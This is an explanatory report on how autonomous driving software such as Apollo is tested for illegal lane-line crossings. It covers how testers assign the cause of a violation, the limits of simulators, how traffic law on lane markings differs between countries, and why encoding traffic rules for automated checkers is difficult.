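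Lu and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which other vehicles caused all 1,109 violations, all of them collisions. Huai, Chen and colleagues ran it on Apollo 7.0 as a deliberately simple baseline in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*. The NPC vehicles drove at constant speed and ignored traffic rules and other road users. In 1,097 of the collisions, an NPC vehicle hit the ego vehicle from behind. The experiment is good evidence against crude test traffic, but it provides no evidence about line crossing.

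In their own method, Huai and colleagues let a separate copy of Apollo control every vehicle, so if two vehicles collide, at least one copy must have made a mistake. The tests produced 123 violations that they attribute to Apollo. In nine of these, a car borrowed the oncoming lane to pass a stationary vehicle and crashed while returning to its own lane. In one example, two cars coming from opposite directions both tried to pass a stationary car, and both stopped on the yellow line. One then pulled back into its lane and hit the car it had been trying to pass, which had started moving again.

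The method had no check for illegal line crossings, so it recorded these drives only because they ended in a crash. A car that crossed the yellow line, stopped on it and then drove away safely would have passed the test. Apollo can be set never to cross the yellow line, but Huai and colleagues consider this only a partial fix, because a car may need to cross the line to get past an obstacle and the law may allow it.

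The percentages in the table combine line crossings with collisions, red-light violations and failures to reach the destination. Lu and colleagues don't give a separate percentage for line crossings, but they count distinct faults. Three of the 20 ego-induced faults they found involved illegal lines. DynNPC and BehAVExplor found all three, CRISCO found two, and AV-Fuzzer and AutoFuzz found none.

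The tested car's own software probably causes a larger share of line crossings than of collisions. Another simulated vehicle can hit a car that is standing still, but a car normally crosses a line only if its own software steers it there. The left-turn fault fits this explanation. It appeared in separate tests in which the other vehicles all yielded, all drove aggressively or all tried to overtake, so it seems to have little to do with the other traffic.

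### How testers assign the cause

To decide whether the ego vehicle was responsible, Lu and colleagues started with DIAVIO, a diagnosis tool that uses a large language model. They also used ACAV, which analyses the chain of causes, but only for collisions. They therefore examined the line crossings themselves, using the recorded trajectories, traffic lights and interactions between vehicles.

Two authors independently classified each violation that the first diagnosis had labelled ego-induced, and a third helped settle disagreements. The first two agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.862 (the statistic corrects for chance agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement). They could still have made the same mistakes, and because they checked only violations labelled ego-induced, they would have missed any that DIAVIO had wrongly blamed on an NPC vehicle.

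For line crossings, a tester could also remove all NPC vehicles and repeat the drive. If the car still crosses the line, the other vehicles were not necessary for the violation. If it stays in its lane, the cause is still unclear, because the car may have originally crossed to avoid a reckless driver, or it may have made a bad decision to overtake a slow one.

Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, use similar what-if tests to find the faulty module. They replace parts of the driving software with ideal substitutes, which is possible because the simulator knows the true state of the traffic. For example, the substitute for perception passes on the exact positions of all objects, and the substitute for control moves the car exactly along the planned trajectory. The analysis has three steps:

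1. Repeat the drive with ideal substitutes for every module except planning. If the violation still happens, planning is at fault.
2. Otherwise, replace one module at a time. If the violation disappears, the module just replaced is at fault.
3. Search that module's messages for the last point at which correct output would still have prevented the violation. For planning, look instead for the first planned trajectory that breaks a rule.

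In the left-turn fault, if the planned trajectory stays inside the lane but the car cuts the corner, a car with ideal control would follow the plan and not cross the line. That result would confirm the diagnosis of Lu and colleagues. If the plan itself runs over the yellow line, the car would still cross it under ideal control, and planning would be at fault.

The method of Wan and colleagues identified the correct module for every bug in a benchmark of real bugs. It also identified the correct message in more than 98% of cases when artificially inserted faults were included. Its main weakness is that nobody has an ideal planner to use as a substitute, so it attributes violations to planning by elimination. If a reckless NPC vehicle forces the ego vehicle across the line, the violation persists in step 1 and the method attributes it to planning. The tester therefore has to rule out the other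 vehicles first.

### What the simulator adds and leaves out

Like most researchers, Cheng and colleagues left out the perception module because of simulator delay, in their case a delay in LGSVL's lidar data. Apollo received the true positions of other vehicles instead, so perception errors can't explain the four faults. The experiment also couldn't detect line crossings caused by perception errors, such as a swerve around an object that isn't there.

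Delays can arise inside Apollo too. Cheng and colleagues warn that some modules may slow down after running for a long time and cause failures that are not real faults. Even a short delay matters in line tests because the margins are small. In the earlier example of a car at 10° to the line, the car moves sideways at 1.7 m/s, so it covers 34 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, almost half of its 75-centimetre margin. The researchers used fast computers, restarted the modules regularly and replayed the failed scenarios. Replaying should expose a failure caused by an occasional delay, but not one caused by a delay that occurs on every run.

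Lu and colleagues switched perception on and gave Apollo simulated cameras, radar and lidar. This tested more of the software but may have brought back the lidar delay. The possible delay is a bigger concern for the perception faults they report than for the three line faults, which they trace to planning and control.

Lu and colleagues ran a local copy of the discontinued simulator LGSVL because the published versions of the other tools have stable connections only to that simulator. Huai and colleagues chose not to compare their method with tools that needed a discontinued simulator, partly because of a known problem with how its traffic moves. When a test tells a vehicle to speed up from 5 to 10 m/s, the vehicle does so instantly. An ego vehicle that swerves over a line to avoid it is reacting to something that can't happen on a real road.

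The choice of road also affects which faults appear. When Lu and colleagues ran DynNPC on a roundabout in CARLA, it found an average of 317.4 violations per run caused by the self-driving car. These came from 11 distinct faults, none involving illegal lines, possibly because the roundabout gave little chance for the left turns and overtaking that had led to line crossings before. Their test of the car's centre could also have missed cars that only clipped a line with a corner.

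### Newer and end-to-end software

The 2023 counts are for Apollo 6.0, but Apollo had reached version 9.0 by 2024. Researchers have been slow to move to newer versions. Lu and colleagues stayed with 8.0 because later versions did not connect reliably to simulators. Kim, Han and colleagues (2026) still tested version 7.0 in *SafePlanner*. They ran 20,635 tests of its planning module and found 520 hazardous behaviours, which they traced to 15 root causes. They patched four of these causes, and the failures disappeared. But they checked only for collisions, cars that stop moving and failed missions, so a car that crosses a double yellow line and arrives safely would pass. The experiments therefore do not show whether current versions of Apollo still turn left onto the yellow line.

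Some newer tests cover end-to-end systems. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen spent more than 500 hours comparing five fuzzers in CARLA. They tested two end-to-end systems, InterFuser and LMDrive, as well as Autoware, an open-source system made of separate modules. Five of the seven fuzzers whose checks they reviewed look for lane invasions. AV-Fuzzer does not, which may help explain why it found no line faults in the comparison by Lu and colleagues.

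The study mainly evaluates the fuzzers, so it is not a ranking of driving systems. It found that the choice of starting scenarios can change how many violations a fuzzer triggers, so BehAVExplor's lead over random testing in the 2023 comparison could be different on other roads.

End-to-end software also makes it harder to find the cause of a line crossing. A single network has no separate prediction or control modules to replace, so the method of Wan and colleagues does not work in its present form. A tester can still change the traffic or the images and repeat the drive to learn which inputs matter, but this does not show which part of the network caused the crossing.

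Some recent benchmarks don't measure line crossing. TrafficSignBench, for example, covers traffic signs but not lane markings. Other checks, such as TerraZero's test for leaving the road, can detect a car that mounts a curb but would not flag one that overtakes through an empty oncoming lane, because that lane is part of the road.

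## What does the law itself say about crossing lane markings?

Traffic laws differ on what they forbid at a solid line. Some forbid driving on the paint, others forbid crossing it, and California's rule for double yellow lines forbids driving on the far side of them. Laws also permit some crossings that the box test counts as violations, such as a left turn into a driveway in California.

### Touching the line, crossing it and driving beyond it

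On a California road with double solid yellow lines, a driver "shall not drive to the left of the lines", according to Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21460*. The section is stricter about double solid white lines, such as those between carpool lanes and ordinary lanes. A driver must not "cross any part of" them.

A tyre on a double yellow line is probably lawful in California as long as the car doesn't go past the line, because the legislature chose different words for the two markings. The section doesn't specify how much of the car has to be past the line, so it is arguable whether the car in the earlier example, with one front corner 22 centimetres over, broke the law. The *California Driver's Handbook*, published by the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), gives drivers simpler advice, which is not to pass over the lines and to stay to the right of them.

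Britain uses double white lines for the same purpose. If the line nearer to the driver is solid, *The Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* (2016) require the driver to keep it on the right-hand side of the vehicle, since British traffic drives on the left. *Lines and lane markings on the road* reproduces rule 129 of the Highway Code, the official guide for road users, which expresses this requirement as a ban on crossing or straddling the line. A car with one tyre on the paint hasn't clearly done either, but a strict reading of the regulations would forbid this too, because part of the line is under the car rather than beside it.

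German law has the strictest wording of the three. The road traffic regulation, as published by the federal justice ministry (Bundesministerium der Justiz), forbids driving over a solid line even partly. If the line separates oncoming traffic, the driver must also stay to the right of it. Where a solid line has a broken one beside it, the regulation expressly bans driving on or over the solid line. The Hong Kong Transport Department likewise tells drivers not to cross or drive on double white lines if the nearer one is solid.

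These differences affect which rectangle a tester should use. Driving "on" or "over" a line most naturally refers to the wheels, which favours a smaller box drawn around the tyres. "To the left of the lines" seems to refer to the whole vehicle. The wording also affects how serious Apollo's left-turn fault is. A car that keeps driving with its wheels on the yellow line after a turn would break a rule worded like Hong Kong's, however little of the car is over the line. Under California's wording, the case for a violation is much stronger if half the car is in the oncoming lane.

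The Californian, British and German rules all regulate the car's position continuously, so a signed distance represents them better than a contact test. A car that turns out of a junction straight into the oncoming lane can pass the contact test, but it breaks all three laws until it moves back. California would also forbid this on a road with no centre line. LegalFina's *Section § 21650* gives the general rule that vehicles must use the right half of the road, with exceptions including overtaking, lawful left turns and roadworks.

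### The same paint with different meanings

In Britain, double yellow lines along the edge of the road restrict waiting, not crossing. Drivers may normally stop there to load or to let passengers in and out, according to the Highway Code's guide to road markings. A test that treated every double yellow line as off limits would fail a British robotaxi whenever it touched one while pulling in to the curb.

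The same test could miss the British lines that do separate traffic, because Apollo's map format has no value for a double white line. A map-maker would probably store it as solid white, and the test could not then tell it apart from an ordinary edge line. California's double white lines would cause the same problem, although the state treats them more strictly than its double yellow lines.

Whether to include single solid lines also depends on the country. The German regulation treats a double line as a variant of the single one, and the same ban applies to both. The California DMV describes a single solid white line as a marking between lanes that go in the same direction, without stating a general ban on crossing it. It does tell drivers not to cross solid lines when they merge onto or leave a highway.

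The same paint can have two meanings even within one legal system. Under Taiwan's rules, published by the Taipei City Government (2022), a double solid yellow line between two directions of traffic forbids both crossing and U-turns. Each stripe is 10 centimetres wide, with a gap of the same width. According to another article from the Taipei City Government, a line with identical dimensions also marks stretches where overtaking is forbidden because of poor visibility or a nearby junction. That article mentions only overtaking. A checker therefore can't determine which rule applies from a map that records only "double yellow".

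Taiwan's rules don't apply in mainland China, where Baidu develops Apollo. The mainland has its own standard for road markings, *GB 5768.3*, with editions from 2009 and 2025. Anyone who bases a check on the 2009 edition needs to compare that edition with the 2025 one. The box test that Cheng and colleagues ran on Apollo doesn't require this comparison because it ignores exceptions.

### Crossings that the law permits

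California lets drivers cross double yellow lines to turn left at an intersection, to turn left into or out of a driveway or private road, or to make a legal U-turn. Drivers may also disregard the lines where authorised signs set up off-centre lanes, which shift the division between the two directions of traffic. The DMV handbook also permits crossing at carpool lanes with a designated entrance on the left, and where signs direct drivers to the other side of the road because their own side is closed or blocked.

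None of these exceptions covers a driver who is stuck behind a broken-down van with no signs around it. The British regulations do cover that case. They allow a vehicle to cross or straddle the solid line if this is both safe and necessary for one of these purposes:

- entering premises or a side road
- passing a stationary vehicle
- passing a cyclist, a horse that someone is riding or leading, or a working road maintenance vehicle with the required sign, at no more than 10 mph
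- avoiding an accident
- responding to circumstances outside the driver's control
- obeying a police officer, traffic officer or traffic warden in uniform

U-turns are not on the list. The Highway Code's rule 129 leaves out accidents, circumstances outside the driver's control and police directions, so a programmer who worked only from that rule would write a check that fails a car for swerving across the line to avoid a crash. Official summaries can also be broader than the law. The regulations mention a vehicle entering premises or a side road, while the UK government's guidance on road markings also covers one turning out of them.

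In Britain, the exception for slow cyclists has also covered electric scooters in official trials since July 2020, but only in England. The checker therefore needs the place and date of a drive to apply the right version.

Germany permits fewer crossings. A driver may cross the line at the edge of the road to reach a driveway that has no other access, but this exception doesn't cover the centre line. The rules for the continuous line also have no exception for passing a stationary vehicle, but they forbid parking that would leave less than 3 metres between the parked vehicle and the line, so a car 2 metres wide should normally have room to get past. A Munich appeal court held that the line can amount to an overtaking ban in practice where there is too little room to overtake within the lane (OLG München, *Überholverbot aufgrund durchgehender Linie*, 2022).

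The table compares the box test's verdict with the law in California and Great Britain, assuming that the test's list of illegal lines includes the line in question.

| Situation | Box test | California, double yellow line | Great Britain, double white line, solid on the driver's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning across the line into a driveway | Fail | Lawful | Lawful if safe and necessary |
| U-turn across the line | Fail | Lawful if the U-turn rules allow it | Unlawful unless a listed purpose applies |
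| Crossing to pass a stationary vehicle | Fail | Unlawful unless signs direct drivers across | Lawful if safe and necessary |
| Swerving over the line to avoid a crash | Fail | No exception in section 21460 | Lawful if safe and necessary |
| A tyre touches the line but does not pass it | Fail | Probably lawful | Unclear, forbidden on a strict reading |
| Overtaking a moving car through the oncoming lane | Fail | Unlawful | Unlawful |
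| Turning out of a junction into the oncoming lane and staying there | Pass if the box never touches a line | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The box test clearly agrees with both laws only when the car overtakes another moving car. This doesn't mean that most violations in the Apollo experiments were false alarms, because the tasks that Cheng and colleagues set gave Apollo no reason to enter a driveway or make a U-turn. Light touches of the line are a more likely source of disagreement between the test and the laws.

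### A lane-marking rule in if-then form

A tester who wants the check to follow California law could write the rule for double yellow lines like this:

1. If any part of the car is to the left of a double solid yellow line, the car breaks the rule, unless one of the exceptions below applies.
2. If the car is turning left at an intersection, or into or out of a driveway or private road, the crossing is lawful.
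3. If the car is making a U-turn that meets the rules for U-turns, the crossing is lawful.
4. If signs direct traffic across the line or set up off-centre lanes, driving to the left of the line is lawful.
5. If the car is in a carpool lane with a designated entrance on the left, driving to the left of the line is lawful.
6. If the road has two sets of double yellow lines at least 2 feet (61 centimetres) apart, the car may turn across them only at a designated opening.

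The words "any part" in the first line are the tester's choice, because the statute doesn't settle the point. The last line reflects the DMV's advice that two sets of lines at this distance count as a barrier. Each part of the rule needs different facts:

| Part of the rule | Facts the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Car to the left of the line | The car's outline, the line's position and type, and the side on which the car belongs |
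| Left turn | The positions of intersections, driveways and private roads, and the car's path until it completes the turn |
| U-turn | Signs, the type of district, approaching vehicles, the view in each direction, and nearby rail crossings and fire stations |
| Signs | The position and meaning of permanent and temporary signs |
| Carpool lane | The lane's type and the position of its entrance |
| Two sets of lines | The gap between them and the position of each opening |

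Most of these facts have to come from the map or the scenario, and a lane map may well leave out small driveways. Even the lines can be hard to find in a survey, because California allows raised markers in place of paint.

When a car crosses a double yellow line opposite a driveway, the checker has to confirm from the later rows of the trace that the car turned into the driveway. If the line were deleted from the map opposite each driveway instead, a car could overtake through the gap and pass the test.

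The U-turn exception alone requires several further rules. According to the DMV's handbook, a driver in a residential district may make a U-turn if no vehicle is approaching within 200 feet (61 metres) and the driver can see clearly for 200 feet in each direction. In a business district, U-turns are allowed only at intersections or at openings in a divided highway. A simulator can measure these distances, but the scenario has to specify the type of district.

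For the British rule, the checker first tests whether the solid line nearer to the car is no longer on its right. It then tests whether the crossing was safe and whether a listed purpose made it necessary. Some of this is simple geometry. Suppose a van 2.2 metres wide stands 0.2 metres from the curb in a 3.5-metre lane. That leaves 1.1 metres, so a 2-metre car must cross the line by at least 0.9 metres to pass, or 1.4 metres if it keeps half a metre away from the van. But if the van's driver is about to leave, the car could also wait, and the regulations don't specify how long it must wait before crossing becomes necessary. They also set no numerical threshold for "safe", a problem that recurs throughout traffic law.

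The 10 mph limit (4.47 m/s) can be checked against the vehicle speeds in the trace, but the regulations don't settle at what point in the manoeuvre to measure the speed. If a cyclist is riding at 4.3 m/s when the car pulls out and at 4.7 m/s when the car is halfway past, the exception applies at the start but not in the middle. A tester could use the cyclist's speed at the moment the car crosses the line, which seems fair to a driver who can't predict that the cyclist will accelerate.

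British double white lines also restrict stopping, even if the car stays well clear of them. A robotaxi may stop there to let a passenger in or out if it can't do so elsewhere. This rule needs a separate check based on the car's speed and its reason for stopping, because distance to the line is irrelevant.

Lines that are solid on one side and broken on the other need a rule that depends on the direction of travel. In California, a driver on the broken side may cross to overtake. But Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21752* forbids driving on the left side of a two-way road in some places, including within 100 feet (30 metres) of an intersection. A check that read only the marking type would miss the violation if a car overtook across a broken line 20 metres before an intersection. In a centre lane for left turns, a car may not drive more than 200 feet while preparing to turn or merge, according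 to Public.Law's *CA Veh Code Section 21460.5*.

### Curbs

The law mainly regulates where a vehicle drives, whereas the box test treats a curb as another line. Section 2 of the German regulation, reproduced in DRK Landesverband Saarland's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires vehicles to use the carriageway. A car that drives along the pavement breaks this rule, but one whose tyre brushes the side of the curb while parking does not, because it has not left the carriageway.

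In California, it is unlawful to drive "over, upon, or across" a dividing strip that is marked out by curbs and at least 2 feet wide, according to the 2009 text of section 21651 at Justia. The DMV also tells drivers never to make a U-turn across a dividing curb. A left turn that would be lawful across a double yellow line can therefore be unlawful where such a strip replaces the paint.

If the map labels the whole edge of a street as a curb, the box test reports a violation when a car crosses it to enter a driveway. To avoid this, the checker needs the position of each lowered curb and must confirm that the car used the driveway. In Germany, a driver may cross a solid line between the road and a cycle path to reach a driveway, but only without endangering or obstructing people on the path, so the checker also needs the positions of those people.

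Parking on the pavement is lawful in Germany where signs or marked bays allow it, but only for vehicles with a permitted gross weight of up to 2.8 tonnes. The checker therefore has to know the vehicle's weight rating. Size also matters at German roundabouts, where drivers may cross the edge of the central island only if their vehicle is too large to get round otherwise and they endanger nobody. German law also allows drivers to cross the solid lines around a parking bay. In Britain, waiting restrictions marked by yellow lines also apply to the pavement and the verge, so a driver can't avoid them by putting two wheels on the pavement.

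A simple legal check for curbs could report a violation whenever a wheel is on or beyond the curb, unless the car is using a driveway or parking where this is permitted. This check needs the smaller box around the tyres. Developers will probably also want to record every hard contact with a curb, even when it is lawful.

### Enforcement in California

In June 2026, Kimoon Kim filmed a Waymo robotaxi stopped to the left of the double yellow line in heavy World Cup traffic in Inglewood, near Los Angeles. *Waymo car caught driving in wrong lane* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports that the car then cut off a driver and merged back into the correct lane. The report mentions no left turn, U-turn or sign that would make this lawful under section 21460.

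The box test would probably have detected a violation as the car crossed the line and as it returned, but only a signed distance would be sure to show one while the car stood in the oncoming lane.

Since 1 July 2026, California's AB 1777 has allowed police officers to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they observe an alleged traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode. Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752* lists what the notice must contain: the alleged violation, the date, time and location, and the car's licence plate. The notice goes to the manufacturer, and the officer may tell the car's remote operator that it is coming, according to California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The law refers to violations that an officer observes, so it is less clear whether a bystander's video like Kim's would be enough.

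The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV then investigates. If the manufacturer can't fix the problem, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A notice is not the same as a traffic ticket, because the bill sets no specific punishment, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law*. Police and state governments were still working out how to punish the companies in September, according to DeGeurin (2026), in *What happens when driverless cars break the law?*

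The notice gives the manufacturer enough information to find the drive in its records and check it, but the company would have to write the check itself or get it from somebody else. California, Britain, Germany, Taiwan and Hong Kong publish the rules discussed here as prose, with diagrams of some markings, and a program can't evaluate them in that form. Before publishing a machine-checkable version, a regulator would have to settle questions the prose leaves open, such as how much of a car may hang over a double yellow line. It could also publish sample traces with official verdicts so that companies could test their own translations.

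## Why is traffic law hard to encode?

Article 82 of the regulations that implement China's road traffic safety law prohibits drivers on a highway from driving "over or on the dividing line of vehicle lanes". Taken literally, it forbids every lane change. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built a program that checks Chinese traffic rules while a car drives, described in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*. They interpret the article as a time limit, so a car breaks the rule if its bounding box overlaps a lane line for more than 6 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car can straddle the line for 167 metres, return to its lane and still pass. A test that failed a car as soon as its box touched an ordinary lane line would catch this, but it would also fail every normal lane change.

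The researchers chose the 6-second figure, which does not appear in the law. Filling such gaps in the wording requires interpretation. A program also has to reproduce the structure of the law, because many rules have exceptions or give way to other rules. It depends on observation too, since it cannot apply a rule without the facts the rule mentions.

### Interpretation: words that need a number

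At a green light in China, turning vehicles "shall not hinder" vehicles going straight on or pedestrians who are crossing. Sun and colleagues encoded this part of Article 38 for LawBreaker roughly like this:

- If the light is green, the car is close to the stop line or the junction, and no vehicle or pedestrian with right of way is ahead,
- then the car must exceed 0.5 km/h at some point within the next two time steps.

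The researchers chose the two time steps themselves. But the formula printed in their paper has a bigger problem. It never tests for hindering, which the article prohibits. If a pedestrian with right of way is ahead, the "if" part is false, so the car passes the test whatever it does next. If nobody is in the way, the car fails for standing still, although the article allows vehicles to go at green but doesn't require them to. This affects the results, since Sun and colleagues list a car that stays put at a green light among the violations they found.

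German law has similar gaps. A driver may overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) encodes this as a difference of at least 10 km/h. After overtaking, the driver must move back to the right "as soon as possible". The paper deliberately relaxes this rule because it has so many exceptions. It checks only that the car doesn't change lanes before it has a safe distance to the vehicle behind, so a car that stays in the left lane too long still passes.

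### Structure: rules that depend on other rules

Germany requires drivers to overtake "on the left", but several exceptions allow traffic on the right to go faster. Esterle and colleagues put the exceptions into the condition under which the ban applies:

not in a diverging lane AND not in an acceleration lane AND not in dense traffic AND (outside a built-up area OR on a motorway)

Without the brackets, the ban would apply everywhere on a motorway, even in the dense traffic where German law lifts it, because programming languages normally evaluate AND before OR.

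Traffic rules sometimes conflict without the law specifying which one is the exception. On a German motorway, traffic on the main carriageway has right of way over traffic that is joining. Where a lane ends, however, drivers in the continuing lane must let the others in one at a time. Esterle and colleagues point out that the regulation never makes the second rule an exception to the first. A checker that enforced both could fail a driver for merging in turn and also fail the driver who refused to let them in. The merging driver may not force their way in, and if there is a crash, the two drivers often share the blame.

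Traffic law is also hard to encode because officials can override its rules. In the Netherlands, drivers must "keep to the right as much as possible", but they needn't keep to the rightmost lane in a motorway traffic jam. A police officer's instructions override both rules. Henry Prakken, who works on artificial intelligence and law, used this example in a 2017 analysis of Dutch traffic law. A check for keeping right therefore needs exceptions for traffic jams and for police instructions. The traffic-jam exception needs its own exception, because an officer may order drivers in a jam back into the right-hand lane.

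Rules also refer to one another. China's Article 52, on junctions without traffic lights, applies "in addition to" two clauses of Article 51. It then ranks the vehicles: traffic from the right goes first, turning vehicles yield to those going straight, and vehicles turning right yield to oncoming vehicles turning left. Sun and colleagues reduced this ranking to a single variable, which is true whenever a vehicle with priority is ahead. This keeps their formula to three short lines, but the ranking is now applied in the code that sets the variable, so someone who reviews only the formula can't tell whether the ranking is right.

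Exceptions to traffic rules can be vague. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) discusses a car whose lane lies between a continuous line and a pavement, so it may not overtake. The French rule that vehicles must stay on the roadway has an exception for "absolute emergency". Encoding the exception is easy, but the program still has to decide what counts as an emergency.

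Some provisions are advice rather than strict rules. The British Highway Code uses "MUST" where breaking a rule is an offence, and words such as "should" or "take extra care" where it describes good driving. A checker that ignored the difference would report failures to follow advice as offences.

Yu and colleagues argue that one framework could serve many countries because traffic laws around the world restrict much the same behaviour and differ mainly in their thresholds. This is plausible for speed limits but works less well for lane markings, where the exceptions can differ too. Britain lets a driver cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle, while California generally does not, and changing a threshold can't add that exception.

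### Observation: facts that the program cannot get

Dutch road users "must not cut across military columns and motorised funeral processions". The geometry is simple, since a program only has to test whether the car's path runs between two vehicles of the same procession. But the program also needs a label on each vehicle that identifies it as part of a procession. A tester can add these labels by hand in a simulator, but on the road the perception module would have to recognise which vehicles belong to the procession.

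Drivers' intentions are harder still to encode, because they can't be observed directly. China's Article 47 requires drivers to overtake on the left, so a checker has to know whether a car is overtaking or just changing lanes. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Yu, Zhao and colleagues, used recorded traffic without information about drivers' decisions. It inferred a lane change when a car moved sideways at more than 0.25 m/s. If the car was also approaching a slower vehicle and would have hit it within 20 seconds at their current speeds, the manoeuvre was treated as overtaking. For example, if a car moving sideways is 5 m/s faster than the one 90 metres ahead, it would reach that car in 18 seconds, so it counts as overtaking. With a gap of 110 metres it would take 22 seconds, so the same movement counts as a lane change and a different article applies.

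### Sixty rules, of which 24 were testable

Sun and colleagues counted the rules in the Chinese regulations that constrain an autonomous car. They then asked whether LawBreaker's language could describe each rule and whether an existing simulator, such as LGSVL, could test it.

| Part of the regulations | Relevant | Describable | Testable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rules | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Motor vehicles | 40 | 37 | 21 |
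| Highways | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 57 | 24 |

Three rules were rejected as too vague to describe. One is Article 65, which requires drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff. The other two are clauses of Article 48, one of which covers priority on mountain roads. Most of the remaining failures involved the simulator's maps. These had no railway tracks, so the rule on railway crossings could not be tested, and the simulator had no traffic lights with arrows. The rule that doors and compartments must be closed while driving failed because the driving software has no sensor for doors.

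The language could describe 95% of the rules, and 40% were testable, but the first figure overstates how well the language captures the law. Article 42 requires road users at a flashing yellow light to pass "after confirming safety". Sun and colleagues call this rule ambiguous but still count it as describable, because a user can choose a condition that stands for safety. The ferry rule would become describable in the same way if somebody added a variable for disobeying an instruction. LawBreaker already uses such a variable for priority at junctions. The 57 rules counted as describable therefore include some for which the researchers chose a reading, and the count doesn't show that a court would accept those readings. A separate count of the rules that need no invented number, such as a plain speed limit, would be more useful.

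The figure of 24 reflects the simulator more than the law. None of the 12 highway rules could be tested in LGSVL, but Yu and colleagues later checked parts of three highway articles (78, 80 and 82) on aerial recordings of real traffic. The total also depends on how one divides the text. Yu and colleagues split 25 articles of the same regulations into 93 clauses.

### Prakken's analysis and later work

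Prakken thinks traffic law is easier to encode than many other kinds of law. The Dutch rules are few and seldom change. Most are concrete, because road users have to coordinate quickly and have no time to argue about principles. He considers exceptions and conflicts between rules a largely solved problem, since logics for ranked rules and exceptions already exist.

Prakken's main worry is open-ended wording. Article 5 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act forbids behaviour that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. It covers dangerous driving that no specific rule mentions, and it overrides a specific rule when following that rule would be dangerous. A programmer can't list every such situation in advance. He thinks existing computer models of legal argument won't help much either, because they were designed for disputes between two parties, and because Dutch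 court decisions on traffic accidents are too few and too inconsistent for a program to learn reliable rules from.

He compares three ways to make a car obey the law:

- Engineers can design the car so that it cannot break the rules, and verify this before it drives.
- The car can reason about the law while it drives.
- The car can learn lawful behaviour from training examples.

Prakken argues that all three designs need a formal version of the law. A car that reasons uses it directly. With the other two, engineers need it to check the car's behaviour, because whether a manoeuvre is lawful often depends on which of several rules takes priority.

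For vague terms such as "danger", he suggests that a carmaker needs only a policy that complies, not the term's full meaning, and that government, industry and perhaps insurers could agree on standards for such policies. This helps a planning module more than a test oracle. A planner can keep well away from the legal boundary, for example by turning left only when the nearest oncoming car is at least 6 seconds away. An oracle that used the same 6 seconds would mark many lawful turns as violations, so it has to estimate where the boundary lies.

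Driving too cautiously can also be unlawful. Prakken mentions a Google car that Californian police stopped for driving at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 mph for safety.

Later work mostly builds on this analysis or tackles the same problems. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) takes up Prakken's three approaches and proposes a separate adviser that tells the driving software which actions would comply with the rules. The adviser doesn't need access to the software's code, which may be secret, but it relies on the car to report its state truthfully.

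In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) wrote the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can translate into logic. In their simulation, monitors record each potential violation, and separate validators decide after the drive whether it is punishable or falls under an exception. This suits a test oracle, because a validator can use the record of the whole incident. But Sartor and colleagues assume the sensor readings are correct, and accept that words such as "should" may need extra rules based on common sense.

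*Traffic rules compliance checking of automated vehicle maneuvers* (2024) presents a framework for the Australian state of Queensland that includes a step to identify which rules and expressions need further interpretation. That step would make the gaps visible, which LawBreaker's count of describable rules does not, but someone still has to supply the interpretations.

### Where the numbers come from

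Court decisions have the strongest legal basis, but they are rare and narrow. The 10 km/h figure that Esterle and colleagues use for overtaking comes from a German ruling about trucks, which they applied to cars because they found no other figure. Court decisions can also change which events a program has to check. The German regulation doesn't define overtaking, so Esterle and colleagues followed a 1968 decision by Germany's Federal Court of Justice and counted passing another vehicle as overtaking, even without a lane change.

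Without a ruling, engineers have to use their own judgement. German law relaxes the duty to keep right if "traffic density justifies" it, but doesn't specify how dense the traffic must be. Esterle and colleagues call traffic dense when at least eight other vehicles are within 20 metres of the car. On a two-lane carriageway, that means about one vehicle every 9 metres in each lane. Traffic that tight is barely moving, so the check would probably deny the exception to many drivers who could reasonably claim it.

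Engineers can also calculate a threshold from physics, such as the distance a car needs to stop. Yu and colleagues consider such values suitable for planning but often too strict for accusing a driver of an offence. They instead derived their thresholds from how people drive, using 53,761 vehicle trajectories from four Chinese highways and 30,953 trajectories of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from four intersections in different cities.

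They used two principles to interpret "impede" and "interfere". "No Crashes" means that the manoeuvre must not create a risk of collision. "No Changes" means that it must not force another vehicle to change its behaviour. For example, they treated a vehicle going straight on as disturbed if it braked at more than 0.7 m/s² while another turned left in front of it. They took this threshold from a United Nations regulation on brakes, under which the brake lights should stay off during gentler slowing.

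| Legal wording | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Not to drive "over or on" a lane line | At most 6 seconds on the line |
| Not to "impede" the vehicle ahead when changing lanes | At least 1.8 seconds to collision at current speeds |
| Not to "impede" the vehicle behind in the new lane | A distance that depends on the speed difference |
| Not to "interfere" with oncoming traffic when turning left | At least 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles' arrival times at the point where their paths cross |

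A car changing lanes must leave 13.6 metres to the vehicle behind if both travel at the same speed. The required distance grows by 3.4 metres for each m/s by which the vehicle behind is faster, to a maximum of 50 metres. If the car changing lanes is more than 4 m/s faster, the required distance is zero, so it may pull in with almost no gap.

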